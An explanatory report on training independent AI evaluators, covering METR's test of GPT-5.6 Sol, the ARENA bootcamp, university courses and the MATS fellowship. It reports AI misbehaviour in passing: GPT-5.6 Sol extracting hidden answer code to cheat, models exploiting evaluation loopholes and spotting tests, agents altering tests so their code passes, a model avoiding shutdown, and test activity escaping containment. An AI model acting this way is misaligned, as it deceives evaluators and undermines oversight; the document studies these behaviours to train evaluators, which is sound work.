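# How independent AI evaluators are trained outside frontier developers

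## What does an AI evaluator do, and what counts as training outside a developer?

An AI evaluator tests AI models to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. The work centres on models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The frontier moves as models improve, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at a year behind the best models on a broad set of benchmarks. Frontier developers test their own models, but they have a commercial interest in the results, so other bodies test the models too. Some are independent testing organisations, which are outside both government and the developers, such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and Apollo Research. Others are government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and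 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An independent evaluator is a person who does this work for an employer that is neither a frontier developer nor controlled by one.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a computer network. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its user when deception would help it finish a task. A model may have an ability that it rarely displays, so evaluators have to draw it out with better prompts, tools or extra training, a process called elicitation. Without elicitation, a test can badly understate what the model can do.

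### One evaluation, step by step

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The test is a useful example because the measurement partly failed, for reasons that show a lot about an evaluator's job. Evaluations of this kind have eight steps, each requiring its own skill.

| Step | Skill it needs |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Knowing how a harm could come about, and turning that into something measurable |
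| Task design | Writing realistic tasks with a checkable result |
| Agent set-up | Software engineering, including secure test environments |
| Elicitation | Machine-learning experimentation |
| Human baseline | Running experiments with human participants |
| Statistics | Modelling results and their uncertainty |
| Reading transcripts | Spotting cheating, refusals and broken tasks in long logs |
| Report | Claiming no more than the evidence supports, and handling confidential material |

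A threat model is an account of how an AI system could lead to harm. One of METR's concerns is that AI agents could automate AI research itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that, on some economic models, this could compress many years of progress into months. An agent could automate AI research only if it could complete long technical tasks, so METR measures how long a task an agent can complete. The threat model also shapes smaller choices. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that an evaluator who worries about inexperienced attackers should write prompts as an inexperienced person would, perhaps by copying them from recorded sessions.

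METR's suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a flag hidden in a target computer system. Tasks that can be scored automatically are less realistic, because most jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Someone also has to keep writing harder tasks as models improve. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method, the best models managed tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

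The model then needs software around it. Earlier evaluations mostly questioned a model as a chatbot user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An agent evaluation wraps the model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes the results of each action back to it in a loop. Much of this software is free. UK AISI released its evaluation framework, Inspect, as open source, and METR did the same with Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at scale, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A student with no connection to any developer can therefore practise on tools that professionals use. Containment, which means keeping the model's activity within the intended boundaries of a test, is harder to practise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which model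 activity went beyond those boundaries in a cybersecurity test.

Elicitation is a series of experiments. METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small "dev set" of tasks, then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set. The separation matters because an evaluator who tunes prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, treats this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its starting point is a three-way split: two to five items for free exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. (These are rules of thumb. With a very large set of items, the tuning share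 can be much smaller.)

METR measures a task's length with a human baseline. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that someone doing similar work in their own job would probably be faster, because the contractors start with much less context, so a "two-hour" task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire.

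The statistics join the two sets of results. METR launches six runs per task, around 1,000 in all, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures. For a task that takes a human expert time $t$, the predicted chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the "50% time horizon", the headline number. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve: setting $p = 0.8$ gives $t = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of $h$ if $\beta = 1$. Both horizons measure the difficulty of tasks in human time. Neither is the time that the agent spends working. In theory the runs take about a day. In practice infrastructure fails and tasks turn out to need repair, and METR puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more.

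The next step, reading transcripts, showed that the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement was unreliable. A transcript is the full log of what the model wrote and did. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them. They found more cheating than METR had detected in any public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, while discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

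The choice of how to classify some logs changed the headline number more than twentyfold, with the curve-fitting method unchanged. Reading transcripts is therefore at least as important as the statistics, and probably harder to teach from a textbook. It is also becoming more necessary, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. METR had set out to measure a capability, but the transcripts also gave it evidence about a propensity to cheat.

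The evaluator's last step is to write the report. METR wrote that none of its three estimates was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That judgement seems reasonable, but it relies partly on data from the company being tested. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, and it told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. To protect quality under deadline, UK AISI staff review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start work on the new model, a practice called preregistration.

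### Four senses of "outside"

"Trained outside a developer" could mean any of four things:

- Employment: the person has never worked for a frontier developer.
- Mentoring: no member of a developer's staff has supervised or taught them.
- Funding: no developer has paid for their training, in money or in free use of its models.
- Access: they have never learned on privileged access from a developer, such as an unreleased model or the raw record of a model's reasoning.

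Ines, a hypothetical evaluator, studies physics and then attends a bootcamp (a full-time taught course of a few weeks) on a grant from a charitable foundation. The same foundation funds her fellowship, about three months of research under a mentor who works at a frontier developer. She then joins an independent testing organisation, where in her second month she helps to test an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement. Her training counts as outside a developer by employment and funding, but not by mentoring or access. If the developer had also donated the model usage for her fellowship project, her training would not meet the funding criterion either, at least on a strict reading.

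Cases like hers are probably common, because the strict senses of "outside a developer" would exclude much of the field's practical experience. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were produced in partnership with the developer, and the three without company involvement all concerned Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen). METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free model usage. Someone who learned evaluation entirely at METR would therefore count as trained outside a developer if the test is employment, but very likely not if the test is access.

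Where a person trained is also separate from whether they are independent now. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, OpenAI alumni founded AVERI, which works on standards for outside audits of AI companies. They now work outside the developers, but they fail the employment test because they used to work at OpenAI.

From here on, "trained outside a developer" has the employment sense unless otherwise stated. That sense is the easiest of the four to check, because a public CV normally lists employers but seldom lists who supplied the computing. It is also lenient, because a person who meets it may have depended on developers in every other way.

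### Why the place of training matters

If developers were the only ones who could train evaluators, outside testing would depend on the companies being tested for its staff, and probably for many of its ideas about what to look for. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. One remedy they propose is extra training for academic researchers. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models. A signatory may go without if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable, but it must then account for the added uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The European think tank interface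 recommended a similar exemption because the evaluation field is so young. The exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that if too few are trained, models can go without outside testing.

### The routes

People can learn the work through five routes without first joining a developer. The table shows the usual pattern for each, but individual programmes vary, most of all in whom they admit. Readers can compare these routes with the Code's indicative qualifications for members of an evaluation team: a PhD or equivalent research or engineering experience, a published evaluation method they developed that has passed peer review or is widely used, or three years of relevant work. A few weeks of teaching can only begin to prepare someone to meet any of these.

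| Route | Usual length | Usual entry level | What it mainly produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootcamp | A few weeks, full-time | Some programming and mathematics | Working skill with models and evaluation software |
| University course | About one term, part-time | Enrolled students with some technical background | Grounding in methods, often with a small project |
| Fellowship | About three months | Technical or research ability, shown in a competitive application | A piece of research and a mentor's reference |
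| Government AI institute | Open-ended employment | Technical or subject expertise | Evaluators with practice on live tests, some of them before release |
| Independent testing organisation | Open-ended employment | Strong engineering or research ability | Evaluators who have worked on tests from threat model to report |

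## What do bootcamps and university courses teach?

Bootcamps mostly teach people to build evaluations, while university courses mostly teach them to judge whether an evaluation measures what its designers intended. Evaluators need both skills, but few courses teach both in any depth.

The best-documented bootcamp is ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which runs at a shared office for AI safety groups in London and publishes a detailed report after each round. It trains research engineers for AI safety in general, so only one of its five weeks covers evaluation. The first week, which is optional, covers neural networks. The next three weeks cover, in order, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation, and the last week is for a capstone project. Participants mostly work through programming exercises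 in pairs, with teaching assistants on call.

Admission is competitive. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview, and ARENA looks for people who program well in Python and seem likely to work on AI safety rather than general AI development. ARENA 8.0, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, received 571 applications. Its report gives the number of people selected as 30 in one place and 35 in another, but 35 fits better because eight of the 35 could not come and 27 people started. Twenty-six finished. Twelve of those held a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, so the results below come from a strong and motivated group.

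ARENA is outside the frontier developers in its funding, since the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports it, but only partly outside in its mentoring. Its founder, Callum McDougall, works at Google DeepMind and wrote the newest chapter of the curriculum, and other DeepMind staff gave talks. The guest speakers in the evaluations week, though, came from Apollo Research and the non-profit Arcadia Impact.

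### The evaluations week

The topics roughly follow the order of a real evaluation. Participants learn threat modelling, how to call language models from their own programs, and how to make a model generate test questions in bulk. They then run the questions on current models with UK AISI's Inspect, and finally build an agent and improve its scaffold. ARENA 8.0 added material on AI control, which covers ways of using a model safely even if it is working against its users. For the ninth round, scheduled for October and November 2026, ARENA planned a similar week, with control as an option and some case studies of evaluations.

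The following exercise is an illustration of this method, not one of ARENA's own, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a charity lets an AI agent send receipts to donors. The agent sometimes makes mistakes, and a manager relies on its weekly summary to catch them. If the agent tends to leave its own mistakes out of the summary, errors will pile up without anyone noticing. In this threat model, the propensity a student can measure is how often the model hides its own mistake when it could report it.

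The student writes ten questions by hand. In one of them, the model has sent 40 receipts with the wrong amount, nobody has noticed, and the manager wants a one-line summary of the week. One answer option mentions the error, and the other says only that the receipts went out. Ten questions are too few, so the student gives them to a language model as examples and asks for 20 variations on each, in settings such as a hospital rota or a warehouse. The student then prompts a model to grade every draft against written criteria and replaces the drafts that score badly, ending with 200 questions.

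The student still has to read a good sample of the remaining questions, because generated ones tend to share flaws. For example, the honest answer may always be the longer one, or the scenario may be so heavy-handed that any capable model would recognise an ethics test and answer accordingly.

In Inspect, the student then combines three parts into a task: a dataset of questions, a solver that puts each question to the model and collects its answer, and a scorer that checks the answer against the key. The student also shuffles the answer options, so that a model that tends to pick the first one doesn't appear honest or dishonest just because of their order. This all takes little code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation lists over 200 ready-made evaluations that a beginner can run or copy, and its *Tutorial* has worked examples of multiple-choice tests, agents and log analysis.

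Say the model hides the mistake in 54 of 200 questions, or 27%. The standard error of a proportion $p$ over $n$ independent questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 33%. A second model hides the mistake in 40 questions, or 20%. It looks more honest, but the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 15 percentage points, so the student cannot tell the two models apart. (This treats the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow the interval.)

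Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 200 questions grew out of ten examples and the questions in each family resemble one another. With $m$ questions per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers within a family, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 questions per family and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the 200 questions provide about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval around 27% widens to roughly 17% to 37%. Writing more examples by hand would narrow the interval, while generating another thousand variations on the same ten would barely help.

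The student also needs a baseline to compare the 27% with. One option is to ask the same questions with the mistake made by a colleague instead of the model. If the model leaves out the colleague's mistakes 25% of the time, it probably tends to write short, cheerful summaries, and the test provides little evidence that it protects itself.

Finally, the student turns the question into an agent task. Inside a sandbox (a sealed test environment), the model gets a mailbox, a spreadsheet of receipts and a log of its earlier work, and has to write the weekly summary. A scorer then checks whether the summary mentions the error. This is a better test because it records what the model does rather than which answer it picks. But it is also easier to misread, because an agent that never opens the spreadsheet will not report the error either, and the scorer will count this as hiding it. The student has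 to read the transcripts to separate dishonesty from incompetence, and then improve the prompt or the tools until the agent reliably finds the error.

### What ARENA's participants reported

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and on the last day. They rate their own skill from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table compares ARENA 8.0 with the previous round, when ARENA asked most of the same questions.

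| | ARENA 7.0 (January–February 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 370 | 571 |
| Finishers | 29 | 26 |
| Self-rated skill in evaluations | 4.5 before, 7.9 after | 3.7 before, 7.3 after |
| Confidence in designing an evaluation | 6.4 before, 9.3 after | 5.0 before, 8.1 after |
| Estimated time to learn the evaluations week alone | 1.6 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Chose evaluations as their favourite part | 4 of 29 | 1 of 26 |

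ARENA 8.0 participants finished more confident in evaluations than in interpretability (about 6.4) or reinforcement learning (6.0). But they thought the evaluations week's material would have taken them the least time to learn on their own, at 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for interpretability, 2.6 for the fundamentals and 3.3 for reinforcement learning.

This may be because evaluation is easier to learn, or because the week stops before the hard part. Apollo Research does tell newcomers that the field needs less background knowledge than many others, but participants' comments at least partly support the second explanation. They often found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks, with less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical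 significance, both of which are needed to interpret the 27% result in the receipts exercise.

The self-study estimates also assume that people would study on their own without the bootcamp. One participant said ARENA helped mainly because "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", more than because it was faster. Since the teaching materials are free online, structure and motivation may be much of what the in-person bootcamp adds.

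Career results are harder to credit to the bootcamp. At the end of ARENA 8.0, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA. Eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one was heading for a neighbouring field. ARENA does not report how many of these AI safety jobs involve evaluation. Some earlier alumni have gone to METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, and others to research fellowships such as MATS.

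### What self-ratings can and cannot show

Before-and-after ratings record how confident people felt each time they were asked. They are useful for comparing parts of one course because the same people answer the same questions about each week. All 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 answered both surveys, so the averages exclude only the one person who left early, and no unhappy finishers were lost by skipping the second survey.

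The ratings cannot show that anyone is able to carry out an evaluation. A beginner has little idea of what an expert knows, so the meaning of "4 out of 10" can change during the course. Someone who began at 4 and ended at 7 may later decide that they began at 2, which would make the gain five points instead of three. People can also rate themselves too low at the start. ARENA therefore asked participants at the end of the course how accurate their starting ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most said about right, a significant minority said too low, and only two said too high. If the ARENA 8.0 participants were right, their average starting score was probably a bit low and the reported gain a bit too large. But these answers are also self-ratings, given on the last day of a free course that most participants had enjoyed.

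The survey also has no comparison group. People who apply for a five-week bootcamp are likely to be studying the subject anyway, and some of them would have improved without it. ARENA could roughly estimate how many by sending its surveys to people it selects who then cannot attend, of whom there were eight in ARENA 8.0 and nine in ARENA 7.0. This group is small and may differ from those who attend, but it would be better than no comparison.

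The two rounds also show why scores from different groups are hard to compare. ARENA 8.0 had far more applicants for about the same number of places, and more participants with doctoral training, but they rated themselves lower than the ARENA 7.0 group did, both before and after the bootcamp. ARENA attributes this to researchers from other fields being especially aware of what they did not know. This seems plausible, and if it is right, the same score reflects different levels of skill in different groups. Such scores are therefore not a sound basis for ranking one round, or one bootcamp, against another.

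A direct test would be easy to run. ARENA could give participants a flawed evaluation report on the first day and a different one on the last. Markers would count the faults each participant found, without knowing which day the answer came from. Half the group could get the reports in the opposite order, in case one is easier. The receipts exercise alone could supply enough faults for a decent test: unshuffled options, near-duplicate questions, a missing baseline and an unread transcript.

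### The Valencia programme

The International Programme on AI Evaluation teaches only evaluation. ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network for AI in the Valencia region of Spain, first hosted it in 2026. The Universitat Politècnica de València describes José Hernández-Orallo, a professor there who has spent years studying how to measure machine intelligence, as the programme's driving force.

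The programme took 40 people from more than 600 applicants, according to Mason-Williams (2026) in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*. Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of ARENA, paid for everything. Online teaching was planned for February to April, followed by a week together in Valencia in May. Participants received a diploma worth 15 ECTS credits, a quarter of a full year of European university study. The course lasts 150 hours, presumably of teaching, because 15 credits normally represent 375 to 450 hours of work in total. ARENA's full-time week on evaluation is perhaps 40 hours, so the Valencia programme spends nearly four times as long teaching the subject.

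The ten modules are much broader than ARENA's week:

1. Introduction to AI evaluation
2. AI architectures
3. Metrics and experimental methodology
4. Benchmarks, leaderboards and competitions
5. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
6. Construct-based evaluation
7. Mechanistic interpretability
8. Alignment and control evaluations
9. Governance, policy and regulation
10. Real-world evaluations and societal impacts

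Each module has a small practical project, and small teams design and run an original evaluation as a capstone. The in-person week was to include workshops on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The sixth module differs most from what ARENA teaches. A construct is a quality, such as reasoning ability or honesty, that testers try to infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental qualities with tests, has dealt with this problem in people for more than a century. ARENA would teach a student to build the receipts test and run it on ten models within the week. A psychometrician would first ask whether "hiding one's own mistakes" is a single tendency, and whether a model's score on 200 invented office scenarios predicts what it does in a real office. Mason-Williams, a doctoral student, came away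 with much the same habit of asking whether evaluation methods measure what they are meant to.

His account gives the view of one participant out of 40, and it is unlikely to be critical because it appeared on his own doctoral centre's news page. The programme does not seem to have published anything like ARENA's surveys. Its speakers included staff from UK AISI, Apollo Research and the EU AI Office, but also from Google DeepMind, so by the mentoring test the programme, like ARENA, is not wholly outside developers.

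The organisers announced the 2026 course as a pilot and said they intended to turn it into a master's degree in the following academic year. The degree had probably not started by autumn 2026. The programme's website, *AI Evaluation Programme*, still describes the course as "a foundation for the first MSc in the field", and Mason-Williams, writing in September, does not mention a degree. The Universitat Politècnica de València would be an obvious host, but its list of master's degrees for the first admission round of 2026–27, *Master's Degrees Phase 1*, has no title beginning with "AI". The list's omission is weak evidence, because the degree could have another name, open in a later round or belong to another university.

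### University courses and doctoral centres

Stanford University's graduate course *AI Measurement Science*, which ran in spring 2026, has the most detailed public syllabus. Its three parts cover statistical models of test results, validity and reliability, and the design and governance of benchmarks. The course textbook, also called *AI Measurement Science*, treats evaluation as an inference problem, in which the evaluator estimates a hidden property of a system from its responses.

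The main tool for this is item response theory, which psychometricians developed for tests of people. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability (here, an AI model's) and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. A richer version multiplies $\theta - b$ by a third number, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

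METR's time-horizon curve has the same form as the richer version, with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty by timing human experts on each task, while a psychometrician usually estimates it from which models pass which questions. A student who knows item response theory can therefore see what a newcomer might miss, that METR's curve works only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

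Stanford's assignments train students' judgement about AI benchmarks. In one, students analyse six real claims about benchmarks against five kinds of validity, predict what their classmates will conclude, and then argue the cases in structured debates. In another, they compete to predict how models will do on benchmark questions for which they have no results yet, and course staff score the predictions on a private test set.

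The students' projects show what the training is good for. Emma Marie Beharry tested a new benchmark for deception, in which AI judges score how deceptive a model's answers are. She set a reliability target of 0.85, on a scale where 1 would mean that differences in score reflected only real differences between models. A scenario about promoting products reached 0.87, but one about loans reached only 0.57, and no single change to the design would have brought it up to the target. A more serious problem was that one judge's scores for two different kinds of deception agreed more closely than two judges' scores for the same kind, so the benchmark was partly measuring the judges. An evaluator with only ARENA's week of training could easily have built this benchmark but might well have missed this problem.

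For a non-statistical project at Stanford, Ethan Ho built two sandboxed hacking scenarios, a web application and a simulated water-treatment plant, and ran four models on them with a coding-agent scaffold. The models that found more vulnerabilities could also do more damage to the system they were testing. The project was close to what a professional evaluator does, though on a tiny scale, and Ho warned against reading the results as a ranking.

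At least three other university courses are entirely about evaluating AI systems. The University of Rhode Island taught one in spring 2026, in which students worked towards project milestones (URI, 2026). TU Darmstadt in Germany has offered a seminar on evaluating large language models that is based on measurement theory. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems* (Porfirio, 2025) outlines a graduate course in Fairfax, Virginia, that moves from testing a model to testing whole systems, such as robots and healthcare tools.

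Other courses are related but have a different subject. Zrnic (2026) taught a Stanford statistics course that starts with benchmarks and then covers reliable AI more generally. Duke University's *Evaluating AI* (2026) is a humanities course that emphasizes critical inquiry over technical skill. Shorter general courses can cover evaluations very briefly. BlueDot Impact's *Detecting danger*, a unit of an online AI safety course, assigns 40 minutes of core material on them.

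Four university courses, plus the Valencia programme, treat technical AI evaluation as a subject of its own. The true number is almost certainly higher, because many syllabuses are available only on universities' internal websites, but it is probably still small compared with the number of courses on building AI. Stanford's course had at least 17 students, judging by the names on its project page, and the other three do not seem to publish enrolment figures. None of the four appears to focus on dangerous capabilities in frontier models, though individual projects do touch on them.

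No doctoral centre appears to be devoted to AI evaluation, and centres seem to leave the subject to individual students. Mason-Williams, for example, belongs to a British centre for doctoral training in safe and trusted AI, which is about as close to evaluation as such centres get, but he went to Valencia for a course in it.

### Which skills are missing

The table shows which of the eight steps of an evaluation bootcamps and university courses cover. It is based on published syllabuses, so individual teachers may well cover more.

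| Step | ARENA | Valencia and Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Taught at the start of the week | Partly, through risk and policy |
| Task design | Taught by building a benchmark | Taught in depth, through validity |
| Agent set-up | Taught by building an agent | In some projects |
| Elicitation | Introduced with agents | Not a listed topic |
| Human baseline | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic |
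| Statistics | Thin; participants asked for more | Central |
| Reading transcripts | Some, in newer exercises | Not a listed topic |
| Report | Capstone project | Capstone or technical report |

ARENA is strongest in agent set-up, which is also where AI models now help most. ARENA used to tell students to write the code without an AI assistant, but *New ARENA material*, a 2026 post announcing the curriculum's expansion, leans towards using one to move faster and completing by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. The post also warns that AI agents write decent first drafts of evaluations but may, as they keep revising, change the tests so that their own code passes. A person who cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one will not catch this, so the measurement half of the training will probably gain value relative to the engineering half, though most employers will still want both.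 Assessment also has to adapt. URI reserves the right to re-examine any submitted work orally to make sure that the student understands it.

The newer ARENA exercises give students some practice in reading transcripts. In one set, students examine an experiment in which a model took steps to avoid being switched off before it had finished its tasks, and they test whether the behaviour was really misaligned or had a more ordinary explanation, such as confusion. In another, they build a small "investigator agent", a model that holds long conversations with a second model to draw out bad behaviour. However, these exercises use a few well-chosen cases, while evaluators in a test like METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol first have to find the suspicious runs.

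Neither bootcamps nor university courses seem to teach students how to measure human baselines. Paying professionals is too expensive for a class, but students could time themselves on one another's tasks. They would soon find out how many instructions are ambiguous and how much completion times vary from person to person.

Bootcamps and university courses also don't teach secure containment. A beginner's agent runs in a ready-made sandbox and has little reason or ability to escape. An evaluator who tests a strong hacking model needs to know how sandboxes fail, and the incidents at OpenAI's testing partners suggest that even professionals find containment hard.

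The remaining gap, practice working under a developer's time limits and publication rules, is the hardest to fill in a classroom. Students set their own deadlines, test models that anyone can use and publish what they like, whereas a professional may have only a few days with an unreleased model and must then clear the report with its developer. None of the published syllabuses includes an exercise that simulates these conditions. A course could reproduce some of them, for instance by giving students three days with an unfamiliar model and having a teacher play a developer who wants a paragraph removed.

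## How do research fellowships turn newcomers into evaluators?

Research fellowships teach evaluation by apprenticeship. A fellow works on one research project under a mentor who already does that kind of work, and tries to finish with a paper or a tool. The best-documented fellowship is MATS, an American non-profit programme with offices in Berkeley and London. It has no syllabus, and MATS (2026) suggested in a post for applicants that people who mainly want a structured curriculum reconsider applying.

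MATS covers all of AI safety, from mathematical theory to biosecurity. Evaluation falls mostly within its Empirical track, which is for experiments on AI models. The programme has grown quickly, from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 to a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It began running three cohorts a year in autumn 2026.

### From application to offer

MATS says applicants for the cohort starting on 19 January 2027 had until 6 September to describe their background, write short essays, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced on the Empirical track then took one or two standard assessments of research judgement and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Next they applied to and ranked streams, which are groups of fellows who work with one mentor or team. Mentors reviewed the applications in October and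 early November, often with their own interviews and work tests, and ranked the applicants they wanted. A matching process combined the two sets of rankings.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data on a separate website, covers the summer 2026 cohort in detail. One of its chapters, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, has these figures:

| Stage | Applicants remaining | Share of all applicants |
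|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from a stream, such as an interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut came before mentors reviewed anyone. Language models graded each application against written criteria, and for the Empirical track MATS combined the grades into a single score:

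$$S = 0.50\,rR + 0.35\,(0.50M + 0.30E + 0.20Q) + 0.15P$$

$R$ is research skill, $M$ machine-learning engineering, $E$ software engineering, $Q$ mathematics and $P$ soft skills. The multiplier $r$ is 1 if the applicant's research experience bears directly on the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is from an adjacent field and 0.60 if it is from a distant one. A distant field can therefore lower an applicant's score by up to a fifth of the maximum, which is more than perfect soft skills can add. This partly conflicts with MATS's aim of finding people whom traditional routes overlook.

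The score agreed fairly well with mentors' choices. Another chapter, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, compared applicants ranked by at least one stream with those ranked by none. In a random pair with one applicant from each group, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But streams rarely got to rank applicants the score had already removed, and among applicants who reached mentor review, the figure fell to 68%.

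Evaluation mentors' choices of applicants were harder to predict than most. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* classifies 11 of 34 Empirical streams as dangerous-capability evaluation, and these streams ranked 60 of their 699 applicants. A statistical model using the applicants' grades put pairs of applicants in the right order 67% of the time for evaluation streams, compared with 84% for interpretability streams. Evaluation mentors may be looking for something the grades don't capture, such as care in reading logs, or they may differ more from one another.

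Predicting who will do well once admitted is even harder. Across three cohorts, scores on an earlier coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This is partly a statistical effect, because if nearly everyone admitted has a good score, the scores vary too little to correlate much with anything. The analysis nevertheless recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still sets a coding test for the Empirical track, though it may not be the same one.

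*Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who had accepted a place when the analysis was done, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. An applicant who gets an offer therefore has a reasonable chance of learning evaluation from the particular team they wanted.

### Twelve weeks and an extension

MATS says fellows in its winter 2027 cohort get $6,400 a month, plus free housing, meals and travel. The stipend totals $19,200 for the twelve weeks, up from $15,000 in summer 2026. Fellows also get a compute budget for processors and model usage, worth up to $16,000 a month in technical streams and $8,000 in others. MATS's application page lists a total compute budget of $24,000, which is three months at the lower rate. The budget matters to evaluators because agent tests such as METR's use a lot of computing.

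In the first weeks, the fellow and mentor turn a rough idea into a project that fits the time available. The fellow submits a research plan about midway through and presents the results at a symposium at the end. In between, the fellow runs experiments, finds their flaws and changes the plan. A fellow may spend three weeks on a test before finding that it measures the wrong thing. Bootcamps have no time to teach this process, and their exercises generally have known solutions.

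MATS tells fellows to expect 40 hours of work a week, including at least one hour with their mentor. Over 12 weeks, that guarantees 12 hours of mentor time out of 480, plus messages. Many mentors give more, but fellows still work mostly without them.

MATS also has research managers on staff, who meet most fellows and mentors every week. They help fellows whose projects have stalled, comment on research plans and track deadlines, and they may also advise on careers and publication. They need not be experts on evaluation. Much of their job is to notice early that a fellow is stuck, which a mentor who sees the fellow for an hour a week can easily miss.

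After the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, currently at $7,680 a month. Decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far. MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply, and about 75% of all fellows continue. Most fellows therefore stay for nine months or more, though MATS is usually described as a three-month fellowship. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. When MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension, it found that research managers had helped more than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved.

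What fellows learn is hard to separate from what they gain in reputation. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 alumni survey in which 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill and 30 with strengthening their CV.

### Streams led by UK AISI staff

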